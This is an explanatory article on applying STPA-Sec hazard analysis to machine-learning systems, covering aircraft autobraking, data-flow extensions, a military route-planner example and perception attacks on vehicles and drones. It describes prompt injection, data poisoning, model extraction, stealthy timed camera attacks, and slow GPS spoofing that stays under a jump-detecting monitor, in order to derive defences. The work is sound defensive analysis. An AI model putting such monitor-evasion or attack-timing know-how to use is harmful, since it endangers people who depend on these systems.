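# STPA-Sec for machine-learning systems and AI agents

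## How STPA-Sec works and what a learned controller changes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) is a method for finding how an attack on a system could lead to serious harm and what the design must guarantee to prevent it. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation, defence, nuclear power and other industries. Both methods treat a disaster as a failure of control, in which a person, an organisation or a computer gave a command that was dangerous in the situation or did not give one that was needed. Since the mid-2010s, analysts have also applied them to systems in which a trained model issues some of the commands, such as self-driving cars and, more recently, AI agents.

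Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) credits the security version to William Young, a former US Air Force wing commander with an MIT doctorate. Young and Leveson presented it to an academic computer security conference in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013) and argued for it again in 2014. The main reference for the steps is Leveson and Thomas's free *STPA Handbook* (2018). A formal standard for STPA, SAE J3307, followed in March 2025. According to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on the standard, and engineers may use it to meet requirements on system security as well as safety.

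### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older hazard analysis methods divide a system into components, identify how each could fail, and combine the probabilities. Leveson and Thomas object that many modern accidents involve no failed component. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensitive sensors in the landing legs. The sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all behaved as specified.

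Leveson's alternative is a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a *controller* sends commands to a *controlled process* and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a *process model*, which is its representation of the process and may be wrong. Safety depends on whether these control loops keep the system within certain limits. The lander's process model registered a landing that had not happened, and the controller issued the fatal command, which was correct given that model.

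Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus others, and took less time and money. But Leveson invented the method, and the *Handbook* cites workshop presentations as evidence instead of setting out the comparisons. The lander accident alone supports the more modest claim that some accidents have no broken part for a component-by-component search to find.

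### The four steps, on an aircraft's brakes

The *Handbook*'s running example is Autobrake, which automatically brakes an airliner's wheels after landing if the pilots have armed it. Autobrake contains no machine learning.

The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A *loss* is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, a damaged aircraft, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Designers must be able to influence it, so a storm does not count, but an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground does. Analysts can refine that hazard into narrower ones, such as too little deceleration after landing. They then restate each hazard as a constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft slow at a certain rate within a set number of seconds of touching down. Leveson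 and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and not naming components in them, because writing "brake failure" at this stage can keep an analyst from looking for other causes.

The analyst next draws the *control structure*, a diagram that places each controller above whatever it controls, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The flight crew can arm or disarm Autobrake and can also brake by hand, while Autobrake commands the wheel brakes. The analyst derives the feedback from each controller's responsibilities. Because Autobrake has to brake on landing, its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed. It therefore needs a signal of landing, for instance from switches that close under the weight on the wheels. The diagram shows who has authority over what, without implying that commands are obeyed or that feedback is accurate.

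In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. A command that could lead to one is an *unsafe control action*, and there are four types.

| Type | Example with Autobrake |
|---|---|
| A needed command does not come | Autobrake is armed and the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing, but no brake command follows |
| A command comes in a situation that makes it hazardous | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
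| A command comes too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake brakes too many seconds after touchdown |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | Autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Leveson and Thomas call these types provably complete. The second type also covers commands of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking harder on one side. Two of their rules are important for security. First, the description of an unsafe control action must give the true situation ("during landing roll"), not the controller's mistaken view of it, so that it doesn't assume a cause. Second, the analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists. Pilots could brake by hand if Autobrake did nothing, but STPA is a worst-case method, and the safeguard might fail at the same time, especially since an attacker may well time the attack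 for when it does.

In the last step, the analyst identifies *loss scenarios*, the chains of causes behind the unsafe control actions in the table. In the first row, for example, Autobrake might not brake after landing because it received no touchdown signal and its process model still has the aircraft in the air. The analyst then has to explain the missing signal. Perhaps the tyres skimmed over a wet runway and the wheels turned too slowly, or a crosswind landing produced conflicting readings. Something similar happened to a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, the weight switches did not close, and the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft by redirecting engine thrust, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and called for high engine power, so the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

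Other scenarios start from a correct command that has no effect. Autobrake sends the brake command, but the hydraulic pressure is too low, or somebody has already switched the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses Autobrake.

### What STPA-Sec adds

STPA-Sec follows the same steps as STPA up to the loss scenarios, although some texts write "vulnerability" instead of "hazard". When the analyst looks for the causes in a scenario, Leveson and Thomas add a question about each piece of feedback and each command: how could an adversary inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept it, or learn its contents?

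This adds a second set of causes for the missing brake command. An adversary could forge the wheel-speed signal to read too low, delay the true signal by flooding the channel, block it, or cut power to the sensors. Like the wet runway, the forged signal leaves Autobrake with a process model in which the aircraft is still flying, so the brakes stay off. An adversary could also cause the scenarios in which a good command has no effect, for example by injecting the command that puts the brakes into alternate mode.

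Because the accidental and hostile causes lead to the same unsafe control action, one constraint can sometimes address both. If the designers require two independent signs of touchdown before Autobrake decides whether the aircraft has landed, that helps against a wet runway and against an attacker who can reach only one sensor. It helps much less against an attacker who can reach both, because that attacker can make them give the same false reading, which rain would do only by chance. The analyst can share the first three steps between safety and security with little loss, but accidental and hostile causes behave differently in the fourth.

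### Losses before attackers

Most security work starts by asking who the attackers are, what they can do, and how they would choose to get in. Young and Leveson wanted to shift attention from the threat, as the immediate cause of a loss, to the structure that let the system become vulnerable. Leveson (2020) later proposed a single definition covering safety and security, and asked security engineers to look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

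STPA-Sec starts from losses partly because a system has a handful of unacceptable losses but an open-ended list of possible attackers. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, add that threats keep changing, but closing one vulnerability can stop several of them, including unknown ones. They compare this to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. Owners can also name unacceptable losses during concept development, when there may be no network to attack yet. The *Handbook* cites a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at that stage, and holds that the same is true of security.

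*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies this approach to protecting an AI data centre against attack by a nation state. Comer and Young listed the steps of the centre's work, cut every step and feature that the work did not need, and only then defined controllers and constraints. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site, and its users must accept delays and interruptions. A team that began with known attacks on an ordinary data centre would more probably have kept the network and added defences to it. Comer and Young report that agreeing on strategy first can cut the work from two months to two days. That figure is their own, and they do not report testing the design against attacks.

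They also warn that adapting the process this freely requires a trained facilitator. After auditing a government's STPA project, Thomas and Young recommend certified practitioners and a formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer wherever the consequences are high. The quality of an analysis therefore depends heavily on who carries it out. This matters when reading published case studies, many of which come from small academic teams.

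### Too little help with intent

The defences a system needs depend on what an attacker can do, and STPA-Sec gives the analyst little help in finding that out. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, met this problem when they applied the method to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, they complained that the method lacks guidance on intentional causes, leaves out data exchange that is not directly linked to controlling the process, and does not cover properties such as confidentiality. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) point out that an analyst who combines STPA with STPA-Sec considers security only when searching for causes.

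The *Handbook* supports the first complaint. Its instructions on accidental causes run for pages, with separate lists for sensors, actuators, control algorithms and process models, but on adversaries it has only the short list of verbs above and a few examples. An analyst who already knows how people attack aircraft networks can do a lot with that list, but one without that knowledge will tend to produce generic scenarios like one in *STPA-Sec Analysis for DevSecOps Reference Design* (Feighery, Reule and colleagues, 2021), which examines 67 control actions in a military software pipeline. For security monitoring, it describes an adversary who learns how the monitoring works, manipulates it and gains undetected access. This is plausible, but it fits almost any monitored system, and the paper lists "actual, meaningful requirements" as future work on more specific systems.

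The complaint about confidentiality is only partly fair. The *Handbook* includes the loss of sensitive information among its sample losses, so an analyst can start there. Leaks are harder to identify later in the analysis, because a control structure shows commands and feedback, and someone can copy data without affecting either.

Several extensions try to fill these gaps. STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues, maps the abstract control structure onto the real components where an attacker would have to get in. Shapiro's STPA-Priv adds privacy concepts, and Yu and colleagues' STPA-DFSec replaces the control structure with a map of data flows.

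*Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* (Altawairqi and Maarek, 2019) addresses intent most directly. It adds attack-defence trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps and attach countermeasures to them. The top of the tree contains only the attacker's aims. Below that, the analyst works out how an attacker could pursue each aim by tampering with each part of a control loop (controller, actuator, process and sensor). The lowest level lists the weaknesses in particular components that would make the tampering possible. The analyst then uses a profile of the attacker's skill and motive to narrow the tree to what that attacker could manage. Altawairqi and Maarek tried this on a cyberattack reported in 2014, in which intruders used a phishing email to enter a German steel mill's network and damaged its blast furnace. Their STPA of the furnace lists ten unsafe control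 actions, including opening the hot-air valve while the cooling pump is closed. Because they already knew how the attack had happened, the exercise shows that the tree can describe an attack, but not whether it would have predicted one.

### When the controller is a trained model

STPA's starting point suits machine learning well. A trained model seldom breaks the way a valve does. Instead, it runs normally and gives a bad answer. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, likewise says that AI systems can fail dangerously "without ever 'breaking'". The four types of unsafe control action carry over unchanged because they describe what a controller does in a given situation and don't depend on what is inside it. But the later analyses need a few more terms to describe the causes of those actions.

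A *learned controller* is a controller whose behaviour comes partly or wholly from a trained model. Examples are a neural network that decides when a car brakes and a language model that decides which program to run next.

An *adversarial input* is one crafted to make a trained model produce a wrong output. The change to a picture or sign, for example, can be so slight that a person would notice nothing odd.

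*Data poisoning* means tampering with a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack happens before the system is deployed, and its effect may stay hidden until a particular trigger appears.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model treats the text as instructions. The attacker needs access only to that material, not to the model or its user's account.

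*False data injection* means feeding a controller false measurements through a compromised device or channel. The forged wheel-speed signal in the brake example is one case. The attack works on every kind of controller.

Autobrake acts on a few signals, each with a name and a meaning. An analyst can go through them and write down how each could be wrong, such as wheel speed being too low or the weight signal arriving late. A camera image consists of perhaps millions of numbers, and no single one of them means "pedestrian". An analyst can't make a comparable list of false values for it, because an adversarial input can leave every number within its normal range. The *Handbook*'s questions about spoofing and tampering also fit less well here. If someone puts a doctored sign beside the road, the camera and channel are intact, and the image shows the sign accurately. For language models, a control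 structure still draws commands and feedback as separate arrows, but both can reach the model as text in a single stream.

A learned controller replaces explicit logic with statistical knowledge. Someone wrote the rule Autobrake uses to recognise a landing, and others can read and dispute it, so the *Handbook* can separate a flawed rule from a correct rule that programmers implemented badly. A neural network has no such written rule for recognising pedestrians. What it has learned about them is spread across many numerical weights and amounts to a tendency to be right on inputs like those it trained on. An analyst can still write "the process model is wrong" in a loss scenario, but cannot open the controller and find the line responsible. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned parts. All of them stopped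 the analysis at the level of whole components and treated the model as a closed box.

A learned controller's behaviour comes from data. If Autobrake has a bad rule, engineers can look for the cause in its specification or code. A fault in a learned controller may instead come from how somebody collected or labelled examples a year earlier, and watching the system in operation may never reveal it. An attacker could therefore change the controller's behaviour by tampering with its training data, without touching its code, sensors or communications. A diagram of the car on the road cannot show such an attack, because it leaves out the people and processes that produced the data. Yet of the 31 papers in Qi and colleagues' table, 29 model only the system in operation. The other two, both on the security of autonomous vehicles, also model its development.

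## What counts as a loss when the system learns

An analyst who adds the training process to the diagram still has to decide which outcomes to prevent. For an aircraft's brakes, the list is short and hardly anyone would dispute it. A learned system can also reveal its training records, or give someone bad advice while every part works as designed. STPA-Sec and ordinary computer security use different terms for such outcomes, and sometimes use the same terms with different meanings.

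### Hazards, vulnerabilities and security properties

For Leveson and Thomas, a loss always involves something a stakeholder values, so the list of losses depends on whom the analyst asks. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions, and it must also be a state that designers never want. An aircraft in flight could crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because designers want aircraft to fly.

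"Vulnerability" causes more confusion. A slide in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* (Leveson, 2019) treats "hazard/vulnerability" as one term and gives it the definition of a hazard. Most security engineers mean something narrower. The US National Vulnerability Database, on NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page, uses the definition from the CVE Program, which assigns identifiers to known flaws. Under that definition, a vulnerability is a weakness in the computational logic of a software or hardware component that causes harm when someone exploits it. The usual remedy is to change the code.

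The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, illustrates the two meanings of "vulnerability". In the STPA-Sec sense, the vulnerability was that the centrifuges could spin faster than they could bear, whereas in the ordinary sense it was the software flaws that let the worm in. Patching those flaws would have left the centrifuges exposed to another worm or an operator's mistake. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected them against both, even if the flaws remained.

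Yu and colleagues use "vulnerability" in two ways in one paper. In the first step, the analyst identifies vulnerabilities where STPA would identify hazards. At the end of the analysis, each loss scenario also "represents a system vulnerability". It is simplest to use "hazard" for the state of the system and "vulnerability" for the flaw.

Even the ordinary meaning of "vulnerability" fits a trained model badly, because a model that an adversarial input can fool may have no faulty line of code. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* defines a vulnerability more broadly, as any gap in a system's defences. One of its examples is the decision to rely on an unreliable model for a critical security task. This example places the fault in the design around the model, where an STPA-Sec analyst would also look for it.

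A security property is a condition that should hold even against an adversary. Engineers usually sort these properties into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, applies all three to machine learning. An attack violates integrity if it undermines the model's inferences, and availability if it stops the model or makes it unacceptably slow. It violates confidentiality if the attacker extracts or infers usable information about the model. The report treats the discovery of personal information from the training data as a special case of a confidentiality violation.

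The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Suppose someone corrupts the training data of a content filter until the filter is useless. Winder and colleagues classify such unreliable operation as a loss of integrity, while the textbook chapter counts it as an attack on availability, because users in practice no longer have the service. An analyst who starts from the loss, which is that violent images reach users, does not have to choose between the two, since the breach of either property matters because of what people lose by it.

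### Misclassification

Suppose a car's vision model mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, this error is a cause of a hazard, as "brake failure" would be, because it describes one component. The hazard is that the car is too close to the pedestrian. The error doesn't necessarily lead to that hazard, since a radar may trigger the brakes anyway.

The distinction affects what designers have to do, because analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint. The hazard "the model misclassifies a pedestrian" becomes the constraint that the model must never do so, which no known defence can guarantee. If the hazard is instead "the car is too close to a pedestrian", designers can lower the speed or add another kind of sensor.

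What counts as a loss is less obvious when the system's whole job is detection. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise on a drone swarm that guards a military base. The losses were injury, damaged equipment, a failed mission and leaked information. The defending team listed false detection of hostile activity and missed detection as hazards. Both are states of the whole system, although they look like misclassifications, and a guard asleep at a monitor could also cause a missed detection. This suggests a rough check, which is whether a statement would still describe something to prevent if a person did the model's job. "The system does not detect an intruder" passes, but "the network assigns the wrong label" fails because there would be no network.

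A company that sells a vision model without knowing its buyers has to assume a use for the model before the analysis can start. According to the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, software alone does not typically lead to losses. Which losses apply depends on where the software runs, and the same error might spoil a photo album or kill a pedestrian. The company should write down the use it assumed, because a buyer may well have a different one in mind.

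### Theft of a model or its training data

Stealing a model, or recovering the data that trained it, counts as a loss under the *Handbook*'s definition, which requires only that somebody valued what was taken, even if no physical command went wrong. That person may be someone the analyst has not considered. The textbook chapter describes an image-sharing site that trains a filter on violent pictures, some of which may contain private information about a user who had been harassed. If outsiders can recover those pictures from the filter, that user is harmed, and an analyst who asks only the site's owners what they value could miss the loss.

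Theft can also cause other losses. An attacker who knows a model's internals can search for adversarial inputs far more efficiently, by calculating which small changes to an input will change the output most. An analysis of a car's vision model would therefore list theft as a loss of the developer's property and also include it in the scenarios that end in a collision.

The third step, identifying unsafe control actions, can miss the theft of a model, because copying a file of weights doesn't interfere with any command. In what Winder and colleagues call an oracle attack, the adversary sends the model ordinary queries and infers its workings or its training data from the replies, without breaking in. Every reply can be correct. An analyst could write an unsafe control action for this, such as "the system sends another detailed answer to a client who has almost enough answers to reconstruct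 the model", but would probably think of it only if they already knew about extraction.

### Following the data instead of the commands

Yu and colleagues designed their extension, STPA-DFSec, to address this kind of blind spot. Torkildson and colleagues had earlier turned a control structure into a data-flow diagram by relabelling its arrows as data channels. Yu and colleagues object that such a diagram may still miss data that the control structure left out, so they draw the data flows from the start.

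In the first step, the analyst picks losses from a general list: harm to people or animals, loss of physical property, loss of non-physical property such as sensitive information or reputation, and environmental damage. The analyst then identifies vulnerabilities, as STPA-Sec uses the term, and links each one to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the analysis includes leaks before anyone draws a diagram.

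The second step replaces the control structure with a *functional interaction structure*. Its basic element is a function, such as encrypting or transmitting data. Each function takes inputs, processes them with an algorithm and produces outputs. The arrows between functions represent data.

In the third step, the analyst looks for *insecure function behaviours*, which replace unsafe control actions. A function can behave insecurely by failing to run, running under improper conditions, or running outside its time limits. "Improper conditions" covers wrong inputs, wrong algorithms, and cases where the function does its job but exposes data.

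The fourth step is to look for the causes of each behaviour. A cause may lie in the function itself or in its surroundings, which Yu and colleagues divide into inputs, how other functions call it, computing resources and communication links.

Yu and colleagues tried the method on a system that locks and unlocks a car by smartphone over Bluetooth, using a cloud server and a controller in the car door. They considered only deliberate interference. The two losses they named were loss of the car and its contents, and damage to the manufacturer's reputation. Three vulnerabilities could lead to these losses: the car might fail to lock without anyone noticing, it might fail to lock or unlock and the user would notice, or the system might leak sensitive information.

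One insecure behaviour of the function that transmits data is delivering it too late. The analysis lists four ways an attacker could cause this delay: altering the algorithm, enlarging the input so that it takes longer to process, occupying the computing resources, or adding switches to slow the link.

Yu and colleagues then analysed the same key with ordinary STPA-Sec and matched the results. Every loss scenario from STPA-Sec had a counterpart in the data-flow analysis, which also produced scenarios that STPA-Sec had not. The matches were not one to one, because many commands use the same function. A data-flow scenario shows which function the trouble occurs in, while an STPA-Sec scenario shows which use of the system it occurs in. Yu and colleagues recommend their extension where data is the main asset, and STPA-Sec where the main aim is to provide a service securely.

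The comparison is weak evidence for the extension. The same people carried out both analyses. They argue that this makes the results comparable but concede that it may have influenced the results, and they planned experiments with separate groups of analysts. Their example of a scenario that only the extension could find is occupied computing resources, which cause a delay, not a leak of information. Their STPA-Sec analysis did find a leak, in which the door controller might expose its identifier or key while registering with the server. An STPA-Sec analyst who asked why registration was late could perhaps also have thought of a busy processor. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the more specific prompts rather than the new diagram.

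The car key contains no trained model, but the method extends fairly naturally to systems that do. Training images flow into a training function, which produces weights. A second function uses the weights to answer queries, and the answers go to outsiders. The analyst has to ask whether each function could work correctly and still expose data. Asking this about the second function leads the analyst to extraction, even if they have never heard of an oracle attack.

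*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) merges STPA and STPA-Sec into one analysis for infrastructure such as power grids and water networks, where software and physical processes depend on each other. It keeps the control structure and, according to Yu and colleagues, adds security constraints so that the analysis also covers security problems that don't affect safety.

STPA-SafeSec maps the control structure onto real components, which connects the two meanings of "vulnerability" because engineers can look up known flaws in those components. For a learned system, a box marked "perception" might become a camera, a file of weights and an update server, and an analyst who sees the file on the diagram can ask who can copy it. Extraction through ordinary queries would still be hard to spot, because it needs no flawed component. STPA-SafeSec therefore seems better suited to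 finding the theft of a file, and STPA-DFSec to finding a leak through the model's answers.

### Bad advice with no attacker

A military planner may act on a system's confident but wrong answer even when nobody has tampered with the system. Whether this is a security problem depends on the definition of security. SEBoK's *System Security*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, includes hazards and disruptions as well as attacks among the adversities a secure system must withstand, so the wrong answer would count. The textbook chapter starts from malicious actors, and the CVE definition requires that someone exploit the weakness, so under both the wrong answer would be a problem for safety or quality engineers.

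The losses can be severe. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military planning tools, lists dangers that include misidentified targets, more collateral damage and unintended escalation, even when a human formally remains in control.

In a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, Josh Harguess of the AI security company Fire Mountain Labs applied STPA-Sec to a representative decision-support system that combined generative and predictive models. The system's control structure covered the users, data flows, models and feedback. The talk's abstract gives three examples of unsafe control actions: AI outputs that bypass validation, feedback that arrives late when time is short, and interface failures that erode operators' trust. Harguess traced the hazards to causes such as misaligned models, a lack of contextual awareness, and missing limits on the AI's autonomy, and proposed human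 supervision, system boundaries and better feedback to operators as controls.

Only the first example is close to what the *Handbook* calls an unsafe control action. Late feedback and a poor interface are causes, and the analyst still has to identify which command they make unsafe. Late feedback might lead a planner to approve a strike after civilians have entered the area. Eroded trust might lead an operator to dismiss a correct warning. Each example then has a controller, a command and a situation, so an analyst can look for other causes of the same command.

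None of the three examples needs an adversary, and neither do the causes in the abstract, which suggests that plain STPA could have produced the same findings. Charnetzki (2025), in *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study*, applied plain STPA to generative AI and found six critical scenarios. One involves a malicious user and another unauthorised use. A security team that considered only attacks would have left out the other four, in which the system produces unacceptable content from a harmless prompt, a poor output goes unnoticed, the user cannot correct a poor output, or the user relies on the system too much or too little.

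Treating the analysis as a security problem adds the question of how an attacker could cause the same failures on purpose. An attacker who knew that certain outputs skip validation would try to influence those outputs. One who knew that false alarms wear down operators' trust could cause a week of them before the real attack. Human supervision may catch many random errors, but it is a weaker defence against an attacker, who can choose the most plausible error and introduce it when the operator is busiest.

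There is also a practical reason not to separate the two kinds of failure too early, which is that malicious intent can be very hard to establish when the controller is learned. A gap in the training data and a deliberately planted example can produce the same confident mistake, and the planner has to be protected before anyone knows which caused it.

### Losses and hazards for a route planner

Suppose an army uses a language model to read field reports and recommend routes for supply convoys, and a planner approves or rejects each route. The system consists of the planning staff, the software and the orders they send out. Roads, weather and the enemy belong to the environment. The brackets show which hazards can lead to each loss.

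- L-1: People die or suffer injury [H-1, H-3, H-4]
- L-2: Supplies do not arrive in time [H-1, H-2, H-3, H-4]
- L-3: Outsiders learn sensitive information [H-3]
- L-4: The developer loses exclusive use of the model [H-4]

| Hazard | Leads to | A cause without an attacker | A cause with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: A convoy has orders to take a blocked or dangerous route | L-1, L-2 | The model treats an old report as current, and the planner trusts its confident answer | Someone plants a false report that the road is clear |
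| H-2: No approved route exists when a convoy has to leave | L-2 | Planners no longer trust the recommendations and check each one by hand | Someone floods the system with long reports, so that answers come too late |
| H-3: People without clearance can get mission or training information from the system | L-1, L-2, L-3 | The model copies a secret detail into a summary for a wider audience | A user with low clearance draws the detail out through a series of questions |
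| H-4: An outsider can obtain or reproduce the model | L-1, L-2, L-4 | A contractor leaves a copy on an open server | An intruder copies the weights, or imitates the model from its answers |

H-3 can lead to deaths because an enemy who learns the route can prepare an ambush. H-4 can lead to deaths less directly, because an enemy with a copy of the model could privately test false reports until one produced the wrong route. The *Handbook* advises against mentioning components in hazards, but H-4 mentions the model because it is the thing of value, not because it is a suspected cause.

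## Deceived perception in vehicles and drones as a corrupted process model

A planted report in hazard H-1 leads the route planner to recommend a road that would be a good choice if the report were true. An attacker can deceive the perception of a car or drone to the same effect within a fraction of a second, using a pattern on a sign or a false radio signal. In both cases, the attacker corrupts the controller's process model without changing its decision rule, so the controller issues a command that would be right if the model were accurate.

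Two lines describe this:

*estimate = f(measurement + disturbance)*

*command = policy(estimate)*

The *measurement* is what the sensors would report if nobody interfered, such as the brightness of each camera pixel or the delay of a radar echo. The *disturbance* is the change an attacker makes to the measurement, and is zero when nobody attacks. The function *f* stands for everything that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a modern car, much of it is a trained neural network. Its output, the *estimate*, is the current content of the process model, for example "a car 20 metres ahead". The *policy* is the rule that picks a command for each estimate. The plus sign is literal for radar jamming, where noise adds to the echo. For a doctored camera frame, the disturbance is the difference between the frame that arrives and the one the camera took.

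Suppose a cruise control speeds up whenever it estimates that the gap to the car ahead exceeds 40 metres. The real gap is 20 metres, but an attacker adds 30 metres to the estimate, so the car accelerates as it should for a gap of 50 metres. An engineer who tested only the policy would find nothing wrong. Following the *Handbook*'s rule about true situations, the analyst records the unsafe control action as "accelerates while a car is 20 metres ahead" and lists the false 50-metre estimate in the loss scenario as the cause of that action.

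If the attacker had added only 10 metres, the estimate would have been 30 and the command would not have changed. The size of a perception error therefore does not by itself determine how dangerous the result is, but research on attacks has mostly measured the error. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) complain in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that attack papers often stop at a misclassification, so the effect on the vehicle's safety is rarely known.

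Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, traced perception errors through to hazards on the road. They attacked openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that drivers can install in ordinary cars. They used a hazard analysis based on control theory to identify the traffic situations in which a false acceleration would cause a collision, and triggered the attack only in those. This timing caused 28.6 times as many hazards as random attacks did. When the tests included a simulated driver and automatic emergency braking, the attack still succeeded 82.6 per cent of the time, while the safety mechanisms stopped all the random attacks. The study makes the strong assumption that the attacker can already read and alter live camera frames. But the result also means that an attacker could use a good table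 of unsafe control actions to decide when to attack.

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) uses a similar table of dangerous situations, but its attacker injects false gas, brake and steering commands. The estimate stays correct, so a monitor that compared the command with the estimate could notice the mismatch. When the estimate itself is false, the command agrees with it. Zhou and colleagues did not alter the commands because drivers and safety mechanisms might detect altered ones sooner.

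### Four places where the corruption can enter

The same false estimate, "the road is clear", can originate in the physical scene, the sensor signal, the data in transit or the neural network's inference. A defence against one may do nothing against another, so each needs its own constraint.

Curran and colleagues call attacks on the physical scene indirect. Their examples include changes to the road surface that mislead a car about its lane, patterns projected onto signs, and clothing that hides a pedestrian from a detector. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports on a physical attack that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, developed against drones that track a target autonomously. Encrypting the camera's output would not help, because the attacker alters the scene before the camera records it. Engineers can train the network on examples of such attacks, which helps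 against known ones but may slightly worsen ordinary performance. A suitable constraint for these attacks is that the vehicle must not treat a path as clear based on appearance alone.

An attacker can corrupt the sensor signal without changing the scene by sending energy into the sensor, such as laser pulses into a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light) or imitation satellite signals into a GPS receiver. Lidar spoofing can create obstacles that do not exist or hide ones that do. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking a car's scan against those of neighbouring vehicles, which view the same spot from elsewhere. Other defences check the lidar data for the "shadow" that a real object still casts after an attacker has removed the object from the data, although Curran and colleagues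 note that a careful attacker may cover the shadow as well.

GPS spoofing is harder to catch when it is slow. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that spoofing has interfered with the missions of US border-patrol drones near Mexico, and warns that gradual spoofing can pass for natural drift. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the GPS position jumps by more than 5 metres in a second. An attacker who shifts it by half a metre a second never sets off the alarm, and after ten minutes the drone is 300 metres from where its process model places it. A constraint on this entry point therefore has to limit the accumulated disagreement between GPS and a source the false signal cannot reach, not just sudden changes in position.

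An attacker may instead alter the sensor's output on its way to the driving computer. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who has compromised a single sensor, perhaps through a supplier or a software update, and can see only that sensor's data packets. One common lidar sends about 175 packets per full sweep. The receiver can check that a sweep has a plausible number of points and that packets arrive at regular intervals, but an attacker who stays within those limits passes both checks.

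Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety in the tests, because the vehicles relied on lidar for distance. Attacks on the lidar led to emergency braking or collisions. The camera attack on openpilot probably had a different result because openpilot depends heavily on a camera network to find the car ahead. An attack is most dangerous when it targets the sensor that the vehicle's estimate relies on.

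A constraint for data in transit is that the computer must accept only packets with a valid digital signature and a recent timestamp. This fails if the sensor itself is compromised, because it can then sign false data. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore add a monitor for disagreement between sensors, which cut the success rate of attacks that create false objects to under 20 per cent. Tracking objects separately by lidar and camera before combining the tracks brought safety-critical incidents below 5 per cent across all their attacks.

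**The inference inside the network.** Malware on the driving computer could replace the network's weights or overwrite its outputs. An attacker can also delay the network's output without changing it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) includes a scenario in which flickering lights or other rapid changes in the scene slow perception down, and the car fails to brake or steer in time. Two constraints apply here, though neither would detect a laser pointed at the lidar. The computer must verify the model file before using it, and the car must begin to slow if no fresh estimate arrives within a set time.

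### Why an adversarial patch is awkward for STPA

Suppose someone sticks a printed patch on a parked van, and a car's detector then misses the van. As with a doctored road sign, the camera and channel work correctly, the picture is accurate, and the network computes exactly what its weights prescribe, but the resulting estimate is false.

Whether the patch counts as a "disturbance" of the measurement depends on the baseline. The measurement has changed relative to the same van without the patch, but if the baseline is the van with the patch on it, the measurement is unchanged and the whole error arises in *f*.

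The *Handbook* covers controllers that receive correct feedback but interpret it wrongly, so the analysis can include the patch. But the analyst has no written rule to correct, and the weights that miss the patched van may recognise thousands of other vans. The analyst also cannot simply forbid misclassification.

A more useful constraint is that the vehicle must be able to stop for any solid object that radar or lidar detects in its path, whatever label the camera network gives it. A printed patch barely changes a van's radar echo. The vehicle will sometimes brake needlessly, because radar also picks up harmless things such as metal plates in the road, so someone has to decide how much needless braking is acceptable.

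### Emergency braking at Mitsubishi Electric

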